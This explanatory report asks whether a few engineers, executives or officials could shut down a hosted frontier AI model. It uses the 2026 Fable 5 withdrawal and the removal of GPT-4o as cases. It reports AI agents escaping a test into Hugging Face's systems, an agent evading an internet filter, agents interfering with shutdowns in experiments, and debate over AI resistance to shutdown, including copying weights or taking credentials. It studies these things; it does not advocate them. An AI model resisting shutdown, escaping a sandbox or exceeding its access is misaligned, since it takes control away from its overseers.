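# Could a small group shut down a powerful AI system without the support of the institutions that depend on it?

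## What would count as a small group shutting down a powerful AI system?

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems that companies offer, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Some researchers think that such systems could do grave damage or slip out of human control, and a common reply is "Can't we just unplug it?" Officials at the British Foreign Office asked Oly Sourbut, who works on AI safety, this question when they invited him to discuss the technology. He afterwards wrote an essay, *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023), in which he mostly answers by discussing the system. He also asks who "we" is and how we would agree to unplug something, but says he has not fleshed this out.

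A small group here means a few people, such as engineers, directors or officials, who work for the developer or oversee it and who act without the agreement of the institutions that rely on the system. These institutions are the firms, public bodies and service providers whose work a shutdown would disrupt, for example because they use the system to process payments, answer customers or write code. If the developer's executives first won the support of their main customers and cloud partners, the shutdown would no longer count as the act of a small group, even if only a few people carried it out.

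### Shutdown and restriction

A shutdown ends the operation of an AI system for all its users. Many so-called kill switches do less. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers to keep the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut down their AI systems, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Throttling a model only slows it or caps its use. Salesforce's MuleSoft unit sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent (a program that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision) or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Halting a whole account still leaves the underlying model running for everyone else.

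Restricting access to a system can lead to shutting it down. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

Some writers use a stricter definition. In *Just switch it off*, Dahlgren counts a model as switched off only once its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, have been deleted. Most emergencies would not require this, since a model that responds to no one is off even if the company still has the file. But keeping the file makes the model easy to restart.

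### How a frontier model runs

To answer a request, computers load the weights onto specialised chips and use them to calculate the reply, which engineers call inference. For the most powerful models, this happens in data centres, and the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners. Users reach such a hosted model over a network, so turning off a phone does not stop it.

Producing a single AI reply usually involves several companies. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* lists the layers as model, serving software, chip, memory and network, and describes the firm's effort to design more of them itself. OpenAI still buys a great deal from others, and Tom's Hardware reports agreements with AMD for chips drawing 6 gigawatts and with Cerebras for 750 megawatts of capacity through 2028. Other firms also sell access to its models. Second Thoughts' *Would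 We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a blog essay from late 2023, pointed out that an OpenAI engineer who wanted to stop GPT-4 would have needed Microsoft's help, because Microsoft ran its own service on the same model. OpenAI has since added more sales channels. According to Sacra's *OpenAI becomes cloud neutral supplier*, a market analysis, firms that keep their work on Amazon's or Google's cloud can buy OpenAI capacity without moving to Microsoft's.

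The customers' own software sits on top of all this and sends requests to the model through an API, a programming interface. Switching providers can be awkward. According to Mozilla.ai's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, OpenAI's newer interface keeps a record of the model's reasoning in a proprietary form that a rival's model cannot read. A customer who has built software around that record would have to rework it if the service stopped.

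The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) says a powerful AI system has no single off switch, because the machinery fills many data centres around the world and backup systems protect the work in each. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public service is more centralised than its research computers and already has systems for taking a model down. Both accounts can be true if many sites take instructions from a few control systems. An accident in July 2025 gives some idea of how that works. OpenAI recorded that a faulty code change reached a cluster that directs work to other machines. Requests to one of its models failed more often for about 20 minutes, and requests to ChatGPT's search function did so for about 35 minutes. Engineers rolled the change back within the hour. The fault degraded the services without halting them, so it is weak evidence about a full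 shutdown, but one change did reach a great many users.

The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so anyone with enough computers can hold and run a copy. The developer can close its own service and take down the download page, but copies that others already have will keep working. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* warns businesses against confusing the two kinds of stop. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point notes that AI also runs on phones and laptops and that "you'd have to find all of it" first. No small group can shut down every copy of an open-weight model, so the rest of the discussion mostly concerns hosted models. The distinction is not permanent, since a thief or a partner with a copy of a hosted model's weights could run it elsewhere.

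### Access, formal authority and support

The ability to stop a system, the right to stop it and other people's compliance with the stop are separate, and a person can have any one without the other two.

- **Access** is the practical ability to stop the system: credentials, control of servers, or physical control of a site. An engineer on the night shift may be able to push a change that takes a model offline, though no rule entitles her to end the product and her colleagues would start restoring it at once.
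- **Formal authority** is a recognised right, under law or company rules, to order the system stopped. If the AI Kill Switch Act passed, the Secretary of Homeland Security could sign such an order without holding a single password, and with every large customer opposed.
- **Support** is active help from others in carrying out or maintaining a shutdown. A respected scientist might persuade thousands of staff and customers that a model should go, and still have neither a login nor an office from which to order it.

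Acquiescence is weaker than support. It means letting a shutdown stand without helping or approving. A small group doesn't need much support if others acquiesce, and they are more likely to do so if the group's decision is legitimate, meaning that those affected have reason to accept it even when they disagree.

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez similarly distinguishes what engineers can interrupt from who may order the interruption. He had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the type of harm. For informational and economic harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, somebody could usually have intervened but nobody had clear authority to. For physical harms and agents, the technical capacity to intervene was mostly absent.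 These findings are language models' judgements about what might have happened, and few of the cases can resemble the shutdown of a frontier model. They do suggest that people can have either the ability or the authority to stop a system without having the other.

Someone must also be willing to shut the system down. Perez recounts the death of a man whose shirt caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, though all were able and entitled to.

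### Who the small group might be

Engineers have the most direct access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Axios reports that OpenAI has since told its responders to pause suspicious activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives a handful of employees standing authority over misbehaving agents, which is much narrower than authority over a public product.

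Executives come closest to having both access and authority, because they can give the order and employ the people who would carry it out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that most AI companies have ways to pull the plug (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Jack Clark*). A board of directors is further from the machines, and its main power is choosing the chief executive. That power depends heavily on other people, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023 when it dismissed Sam Altman and soon had to take him back.

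A regulator's officials would need the company to obey them, or a way to compel it. In the United States they would also need a statute, since Perez finds no American law specific to AI that lets officials halt a running system. The managers of a cloud host control buildings, power and cables. They could shut down their own data centers, probably in breach of contract, but the same model could keep running in a competitor's.

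### Three tests of success

A shutdown by any of these groups succeeds only if it passes three tests:

1. The system goes off, for all users and at every site that serves it.
2. It stays off for as long as the reason for stopping it lasts.
3. The people who relied on it come through without unacceptable harm.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows how the first two differ. The company took it offline in 2016, sixteen hours after release, because users had taught it to post offensive material. A week later, according to Second Thoughts, staff put it back online by mistake during testing. That was a reversal, in which people who are able to restore a system undo its shutdown. Customers or investors who want a system back could do the same on purpose. A shutdown still passes the test if the model returns after its makers have repaired the fault.

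Harm to the people who relied on the system depends on what was running when it stopped and on what can take over. Gulf News notes that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment if the agent has already sent the instruction. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that businesses could have their work disrupted overnight, and another executive thought small firms were the most exposed because they tend to depend on the same few models. A fallback, which may be a weaker system, a rival's system or a manual procedure, reduces the damage. How much harm is acceptable depends on what the shutdown prevents. Averting a catastrophe can justify losses that would be unacceptable if the shutdown only fixed a minor fault.

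### Six ways a system becomes hard to unplug

Sourbut's essay sorts the obstacles into six properties. A system need not have all of them, and enough of any one may do.

- **Rapidity:** it gains power too fast for people to react.
- **Imperceptibility:** people fail to notice its power, or its harmful ends, until too late.
- **Robustness:** it has backups and no single point of failure.
- **Dependence:** people benefit from its continued operation, and removing it would damage other things they value.
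- **Defence:** it can act against those who try to stop it, or deter them.
- **Expansionism:** it copies itself, spreads or grows.

The rest of this report focuses mainly on dependence, because it turns other people against a small group trying to shut a system down. Sourbut compares a system that people depend on to a bank that is too big to fail, because shutting it down would destroy things people value, which gives them a reason to resist. In 2023 he expected this to be the first obstacle to arise, and thought emotional attachment to AI systems might matter as much as money.

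### The main answers

Many people who know the machinery think that its operators have a way to shut it down and could use it. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that at a local level "you literally unplug a cable". He meant servers whose location the defenders know, and he called a global shutdown almost impossible. Clark's assurance is harder to assess, and he himself wondered whether the law should require a switch that outsiders can verify.

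Vermeer also lends support to the view that dependence would prevent or reverse a shutdown. He told Hall that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, the incentives run against using it. Second Thoughts explains that shareholders and customers would suffer a definite loss, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster of unknown kind and likelihood would be spread over everyone on Earth. The people in charge therefore delay, and if they do act, the outcry pushes them to retreat, as happened with OpenAI's board, according to the essay. One reader commented that the board failed only because it never gave a convincing reason, and that a shutdown with a good reason behind it would hold. If the reader is right, a small group would need a clear explanation, which is far easier to supply than an economy that can do without the system.

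Others think the system itself would prevent its shutdown. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI smarter than humans would hide its plans until it had copies running somewhere people could not or would not turn off. Experiments give this view limited support. A September 2026 study of 17 models, summarised in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The study used controlled settings and does not show that current systems could defeat a real shutdown. The security researcher Gary McGraw, in The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), attributes even the Hugging Face break-in to a badly engineered test environment. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about some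 future system, even a group with wider support could not shut it down, so the size of the group matters most for systems that people can still turn off.

The remaining answer is that a few people could do it but should not decide alone. Second Thoughts would give the power to an independent body, probably a public one, with criteria fixed beforehand, much as a range safety officer may destroy a failing rocket. Anthropic took a similar position when it contested the June order, accepting that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and open statutory process. Perez wants the law to settle who may stop what, but concedes that some catastrophic harms would unfold too quickly for courts or agencies to build a record. In such a case, the decision would fall to whoever had access.

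## Could a few people with access switch the system off?

The engineers who run a developer's servers could probably take a hosted model off the developer's own website within hours. Shutting it down for everyone is harder because users reach the model by several routes, controlled by different companies. Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. The number of people needed for a shutdown therefore depends on how many of the routes run through other firms.

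### The steps of a full stop

A few engineers trying to shut down a model that their company offers through its own app, an API and several clouds would probably begin with the app. The app sends each message to a server that runs a chosen model, and an engineer who controls that choice can remove the model from the app's menu or send its traffic to an older one. This requires no help from outside the company, but many companies require a second engineer to approve such a change. Colleagues on call must also leave the change in place, even though they will see a sudden loss of traffic and it is their job to fix such problems.

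Shutting off the API takes a separate change, because customers' software calls the model by name without going through the app. The developer's staff can make their servers refuse those calls. Customers cannot prevent this, and their products may break until they update them. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, people who selected it in the chat tool of GitLab, a platform for software developers, got an error message. GitLab's engineers then removed the model from their service, and users had to pick another by hand, according to the company's incident record, *2026-06-13* (2026).

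Fine-tuned variants are copies trained further for a particular purpose, such as answering a bank's correspondence. A variant can have its own name and servers, so blocking the original may not block the variant. The team that runs customised models would have to list every variant and block each one. Variants can also differ only in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying model. If Anthropic had withdrawn only Fable, Mythos would still have been available to its smaller group of users.

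To shut down the cloud partners' own deployments, the engineers would need help from the partners' staff. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered customers two ways to reach Fable 5 (AWS, 2026). Anthropic operated one of them, Claude Platform on AWS, so its own staff could close it. AWS manages the other, Amazon Bedrock, inside its own infrastructure, so AWS's staff would have to act. Google's and Microsoft's clouds also offered the model. At each firm, an employee who may never have met the engineers would have to decide whether their request was genuine. The natural way to check is to call the developer's management, and a group acting without its employer's backing would want to prevent that call.

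People planning a shutdown could easily forget the copies that developers use internally to write code, test safeguards and help train the next model. These copies often run on computers separate from those that serve the public, and research managers and the people who run those computers would have to stop them one by one. Outside testers may also have access. Engineers who rely on the model for their own work would lose a tool in the middle of the job.

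The stored weights remain after all this, so someone has to prevent colleagues from loading them again. Security staff would need to change the permissions wherever a copy is kept, including the backups and the cloud partners' storage. A system can also come back online by accident, as Microsoft's Tay did during a test.

### When every host must comply

Suppose that five hosts run the model and that each independently complies with a request to stop with probability 0.9. The chance that all five comply is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so in about two attempts out of five, at least one host would keep the model running. For a 90% chance of a complete shutdown, each host would need to comply with a probability of about 0.98.

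Real hosts are unlikely to choose independently, because they read the same news, take calls from the same officials and watch one another. If all five either comply or refuse together, the chance of a complete shutdown rises to 0.9.

A less extreme example is probably more realistic. Suppose the reason for the shutdown is convincing in four cases out of five, and every host complies in those cases. In the rest, each host independently has a 50% chance of complying. Each host still complies 90% of the time overall, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but the chance that all five comply is now 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.81. All the failures occur when the reason is weak, and the shutdown then succeeds only about 3% of the time. Under these assumptions, a group would gain more from giving a better explanation than from following up with individual hosts.

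Links between the hosts' decisions can also make a complete shutdown less likely. A host that expects its rivals to stop has a reason to stay open and take their customers. In the worst case, exactly one host stays open in each failed attempt, a different one each time, and the chance of a complete shutdown falls to 0.5.

A small group's chances probably depend most on the developer's management. All five hosts would ask the chief executive whether the request was genuine, and a denial would turn them all against the group. An order from a government, or one that the chief executive passed on, would make them all more likely to shut the system down.

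### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a government order cut off users' access to a frontier model in a single evening. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on Tuesday 9 June with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block those that look dangerous, such as requests for hacking help. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners who used it to defend computer systems. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and the government did not object.

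On Thursday night, Amazon called officials to say its researchers had found a way to prompt Anthropic's new model past its safeguards, known as a jailbreak. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and hosted the model on its cloud, so it had a good deal to lose from a shutdown.

An official told Axios that the administration tried for hours early on Friday 12 June to get Anthropic to pull the model, without success. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a threat to national security but no details. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) also reports the 90 minutes, citing a person close to the company, but describes them more loosely as the time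 the firm had to comply. Readers could easily mistake the 90 minutes for how long it took to shut the models down. If the more detailed account is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 pm with both models still running.

Anthropic received the written directive at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive was an export control, a rule that limits what may go abroad or to foreigners. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company would need a licence to provide the models to any of them and faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities on the spot, so it cut off access for everyone.

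The officials appear to have intended the shutdown. After reading the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that it meant taking the models offline and called Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). His answer does not settle whether an export control may lawfully be used for that purpose.

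The hosts acted the same evening. At 9:26 pm, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. The outage tracker Pingoru has a copy of the notice (*Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026), and Reuters' *Brief* reported the same news. GitHub (2026), which had offered Fable 5 in its coding assistant Copilot, suspended it across all Copilot products. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm that Friday, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

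Restoring the models took until 1 July. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to prove it had already fixed the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency found its changes insufficient and asked for more, the US official told Axios. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. On 26 June, the government let Mythos 5 return to a set of US organisations, which Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Anthropic began with its own services and promised to restore access on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as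 quickly as possible.

The withdrawal covered the public product, the API and the cloud partners, so ordinary customers could not use the model for almost three weeks. The stored weights survived, and some internal copies probably stayed in use, because Anthropic and the government were testing safeguards during that time. Still, the withdrawal shows that it is possible to take a widely distributed frontier model offline.

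### Why the case says less about small groups

Officials who could speak for the president spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models and gave it a deadline by telephone, but the company acted only when it had a written order with penalties attached. A few directors or scientists without such an order would be unlikely to do better by talking. Engineers with access could act without persuading the company, but their employer could then tell the hosts to ignore them.

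The decision was easy for the hosts. The request came from Anthropic through the usual contacts, and a federal order backed it. Amazon had also raised the original alarm. In terms of the five-host example, the hosts' choices were linked in the most favourable way. A host would have a much harder decision if the same request came from three engineers and the chief executive disowned it.

The government's demand also left users with alternatives. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and GitHub pointed its customers to Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 when it announced the suspension. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people", but the model was only three days old. Few organisations can have rebuilt much of their work around it in that time, so customers' losses were limited. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years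 would be a much harder test of whether a few people could switch a system off.

The order met quick public opposition. Many industry insiders and policy experts reacted with disbelief, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, and Anthropic itself called the order a misunderstanding. Still, the models stayed off until the government was satisfied, and people let the withdrawal stand although they thought it foolish. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, condemned the decision but saw some good in it, because he thought it proved that a government will take down a model even when doing so causes great economic and political damage. He added that people should work out in advance how to do this well. The evidence supports his claim about governments, but it doesn't show whether the public would have accepted the withdrawal if a handful of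 employees had pulled the model.

### Pauses inside the laboratories

A few executives can stop a system much more easily while it is still inside the company. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their work without a government order. OpenAI described in *Path to Astra* (2026) a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

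OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run. According to the Press Trust of India, it also announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

To carry out these pauses, the companies needed their own researchers and, in Anthropic's case, the outside testers. They did not need the consent of customers, who had not yet built anything on models that were still in training. The main downside was delay, which mostly affected the companies themselves. Fable was very different, although the systems in both episodes were similarly powerful. In July, OpenAI's executives could have paused a training run with an internal message, but to withdraw ChatGPT they would have had to deal with hundreds of millions of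 users. Anyone who thinks a system may have to be stopped therefore has a strong reason to decide before its release.

### Published and stolen copies

Everything so far assumes that the developer and its partners hold all the copies of the model. Once a developer publishes the weights or a thief takes them, stopping the model no longer depends only on a known group of firms.

The same calculation as for the five hosts gives much worse odds at this scale. If a hundred independent people hold working copies and each would delete theirs on request with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them do so is about 1 in 38,000. Even with a probability of 0.99 each, the chance is only 37%. For some purposes, such as criminal hacking, a single remaining copy is enough.

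Someone who has the file may not be able to run it. The largest models need many specialised chips, which means far fewer people could run one at scale than could download it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) therefore focus mainly on intervening in computing power. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a grave danger. They write that for a coordinated halt, governments would need, among other things, to track where chips are, inspect data centres and limit what people may run there.

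Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. They judge other measures to be much less ready, lacking even working prototypes. These include chips that report their own location, controls on consumers' computers, and models designed to run only on particular hardware, which would make a stolen copy much less useful. They conclude that preventing the use of leaked weights would be very challenging. Most of the remedies are for states, and a few engineers or directors could not carry them out.

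In a RAND paper, Michael Vermeer, who considered a local shutdown simple and a global one almost impossible, also assessed last-resort technical measures against an AI that had spread around the world. He found that they might well fail and could do enormous damage to the societies that used them. They too would require governments or the operators of major infrastructure. A small group would need to act before the weights get out, while securing them is still a matter of access permissions and physical security.

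### Would the system resist?

Besides the obstacles posed by people and copies, some researchers worry that a sufficiently capable system would itself try to prevent its shutdown. Experiments have found that some leading models keep working or interfere with a shutdown in some situations. The worry also has a theoretical basis, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it continues to exist. Systems with very different goals may therefore all come to value staying on. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because self-preservation would be a means to many different ends.

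In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations. He questions the stronger claim that it is difficult to design a competent system that would shut down on request, and would not try to prevent the request, when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe (human extinction or permanent ruin). Many arguments about human extinction rely on this claim.

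According to Thorstad, instrumental convergence does not establish this. A system may have many goals, and respect for people's wishes could be among them. Even if survival helps with one goal, the system might not choose it after weighing them all. The argument also has to hold in the particular situation where continuing to run would cause a catastrophe, which would wreck many goals, including most that involve people. The alarming conclusion follows only if the system cares nothing for human welfare or gives something else more weight. Thorstad thinks this could be true, but says that defenders of the conclusion have to argue for that assumption.

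He finds the experimental evidence thin for similar reasons. The most comprehensive study he examines used a single kind of task and did not put models in a position to cause serious harm. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown nearly eliminated resistance in two of the three most resistant models, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared when they told models more clearly how to shut down, or gave them the reason for it. This suggests some of the apparent resistance was confusion about which instruction took priority. That is a good reason to be cautious about the headline results, but it does not show how a much more capable system would behave when the stakes were real.

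In a more formal argument, Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, proved that under certain assumptions a system will try to keep its off button from being pressed whenever it prefers what would happen if the button weren't pressed. Thorstad replies that preferences can depend on what people ask for. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could likewise change what a system prefers. People seldom make urgent requests for no reason, so the system should think it more likely that carrying on would end badly. If it also cares about respecting their wishes, it has a further reason to comply.

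Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar instead ask what a system would do in a situation unlike any in its training. They assume that it is equally likely to have learned any set of goals consistent with that training. Since many such goals favour staying on and few favour stopping, they conclude that the system is likely to resist being shut down. Thorstad rejects the assumption because people and current models both apply much of what they learn to new cases. For example, someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one.

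The best reply to Thorstad is that the systems people would need to stop in an emergency are not representative of all systems. A system that valued human welfare and understood what it was doing would rarely be on course to destroy humanity, so the systems that get that far are more likely to care little about people, or to care much more about something else. The strong assumption that Thorstad wants defended could therefore be true of the few systems people would need to stop, even if it is false of most AI systems. He could answer that a system might also approach catastrophe by mistake, and that a clear warning would then be enough to stop it. That seems right, but nobody knows how common each kind of case would be, and a safety plan that works only for mistaken systems doesn't cover the worst ones.

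Thorstad also sets aside the problem of designing systems that do not deceive their makers. This limits how far his argument can answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear that a system would hide its intentions, so nobody would request a shutdown until it was too late to stop it.

His argument about requests is weaker when the request comes from a small group. A request is evidence of what people want, and the evidence is strongest when people agree. If three engineers ask a model to stop while their chief executive and thousands of customers ask it to continue, a model whose goal is to respect human wishes might reasonably follow the majority. Developers could train a model to obey any authorised request to stop, whoever else objected. They would then have to decide who was authorised, and a small group acting on its own might not be.

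With today's hosted models, however, engineers do not need the model's cooperation. They can block its traffic or stop the computers it runs on. To resist, the system would have to act before it was stopped, for example by copying its weights to computers elsewhere, obtaining the credentials of the people who control the servers, or persuading someone to restart it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not trying to avoid a shutdown, as far as investigators could tell, but they did reach another company's computers. Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents, as Perez recounts. During those days, the people who could have switched the agents off did not know that the agents were OpenAI's.

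## How much do users and institutions depend on the system, and who would defend it?

After engineers stop a hosted model, its users may try to get it back. How hard they try will depend on what they have lost, and the heaviest users do not always lose the most. A translator who sends the model a thousand pages a week loses almost nothing if a rival's model translates equally well, but a hospital ward that sends it ten requests a day may lose a great deal if nobody there can still do the task by hand.

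People's dependence on a system is what they lose when it stops, even after switching to the best available fallback. Suppose a company's support desk gets $1,000 of value a day from a model. When the model stops, staff answer customers by hand for two days, which is worth $400 a day, while engineers connect a rival model worth $900 a day. Over 30 days, the original model would have been worth $30,000, but the company loses only 2 × $600 + 28 × $100 = $4,000, plus the engineers' time. Without a rival model, staff would have to answer by hand for all 30 days, and the loss would be $18,000. If the company had also let those staff go, it would lose the full $30,000.

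### How dependence grows

Much of this dependence begins when users sensibly adapt their work to a model. People who work with one model for months learn its quirks, write instructions to suit it and build other steps around its output. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the protests that followed OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o and found users who had done all this. One of them, who ran a creative business, called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". A rival's model may be just as capable, but users have to learn how to work with it. Proprietary formats, such as the reasoning records in OpenAI's newer interface, make switching harder.

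Some customers do not know which model they rely on. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a blog post for website owners, reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions from its API on 14 January 2027. It warns readers that an AI plug-in on their site may run on GPT-4o mini. An owner who installed the plug-in years ago may never have chosen a model, and could first learn of the dependence when a feature breaks.

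A company that relies on an AI system can also lose the people who could do the work without it. After the withdrawal of Fable 5, the research firm Gartner advised companies in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* to separate tasks that another model could take over from tasks that needed a frontier model. The second group might have to "fail back" to humans. That works only if the company still employs people who know how to do the tasks. An insurer that has let a model assess its claims for three years may have moved its assessors to other jobs and stopped training new ones. Its engineers could connect another model in a few days, but rebuilding the department would take months. Managers can easily miss the loss of these skills because the manual procedure stays in the emergency plan long after anyone has used it.

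When a model stops, contracts pass the loss on to people who never used it. A firm that has promised its clients an answer within the hour still owes them one. It may have little claim against the developer, because most agreements with AI providers contain broad terms that allow suspension for regulatory reasons, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Who pulls the plug* (2026). Such terms might not cover a shutdown that three engineers carried out on their own. The developer could then face claims from its customers, which would give it a strong reason to restore the service quickly.

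The number of people who depend on the system indirectly is growing. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees and build products on it for banks, hospitals and public bodies. DXC, another IT services company, plans to integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. If these plans go ahead, a shutdown of Claude could affect bank customers and airline passengers who don't know they depend on it.

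Users can also become emotionally attached to a system, sometimes through ordinary use. In *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, Kim describes a survey of 301 American adults in which practical use seemed to come before emotional closeness. The survey questioned people only once, so it is weak evidence about which came first. Kim also followed 234 university students in Singapore over time and found that habitual use predicted deeper attachment. This is better evidence, though students may not resemble other users. Kim suspects that heavy users gradually lose "reactivation resistance", the ability to keep a system off despite pressure to restart it.

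### Why adoption figures do not measure dependence

Most statistics about AI measure how many people or firms use it, not how much they depend on it. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, so a florist who drafted one newsletter gives the same answer as a bank that runs its fraud checks on a model. OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users includes both people who could not finish their work without it and people who would simply switch to a rival's app. Surveys of firms that run agents come somewhat closer to measuring dependence, because an agent does work that somebody might otherwise have to do. But a firm may only be testing its agents and would then lose very little if they stopped.

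The number of people who use a system can be a poor guide to how much they depend on it. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people, yet GitHub and GitLab could both offer their users other models when it became unavailable. By contrast, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still choosing GPT-4o each day when it announced the model's retirement. Some of those users were still campaigning for the model eight months after it was retired.

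Kiteworks, a company that sells data security software, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro. Its researchers had forecast 60%. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, but a firm that has never practised stopping its own agents probably does not know what it would lose if somebody else stopped them. A survey that measured dependence directly would ask firms what they would do without the system, and whether they had ever tried to work without it.

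### What customers lost with Fable 5

When a company withdraws a model, its customers' reactions give some direct evidence of dependence. GitLab left its users to choose a replacement for Fable 5 and rated the problem at severity 3, on a scale where 1 is the worst. Cosmic, which sells website management software, automatically rerouted its customers' agents to Claude Opus 4.8, according to the company's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026). When Fable returned, the agents stayed on Opus unless their owners switched them back, and some owners may not have noticed a difference.

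For others, the fallback was not good enough. A writer at ServeTheHome, a website about computer hardware, had a software project "stopped in its tracks" because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it. Gartner warned companies not to rely on automatic switching, since a weaker model can make mistakes that go unnoticed. It told them to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour.

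Customers outside the United States complained most about their lack of control. McCann (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that Asian and European businesses were locked out of their AI infrastructure for 19 days with no recourse. Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, said hundreds of millions of people had used the technology and "ran in production" on it, according to Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*. Both descriptions probably overstate the practical loss, which Gartner thought was limited because the model was so new.

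The withdrawal may have had a greater effect on customers' plans. Gartner urged them to design software that can work with any model, and a company founder told McCann that they should write a second model into their contracts. If many customers acted on this advice before they forgot the short interruption, they would depend less on any one model, and a longer shutdown would disrupt them less.

### The removal of GPT-4o

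GPT-4o had far longer to gain users who depended on it. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Thousands of users protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, Sam Altman brought the model back as an option for paying subscribers.

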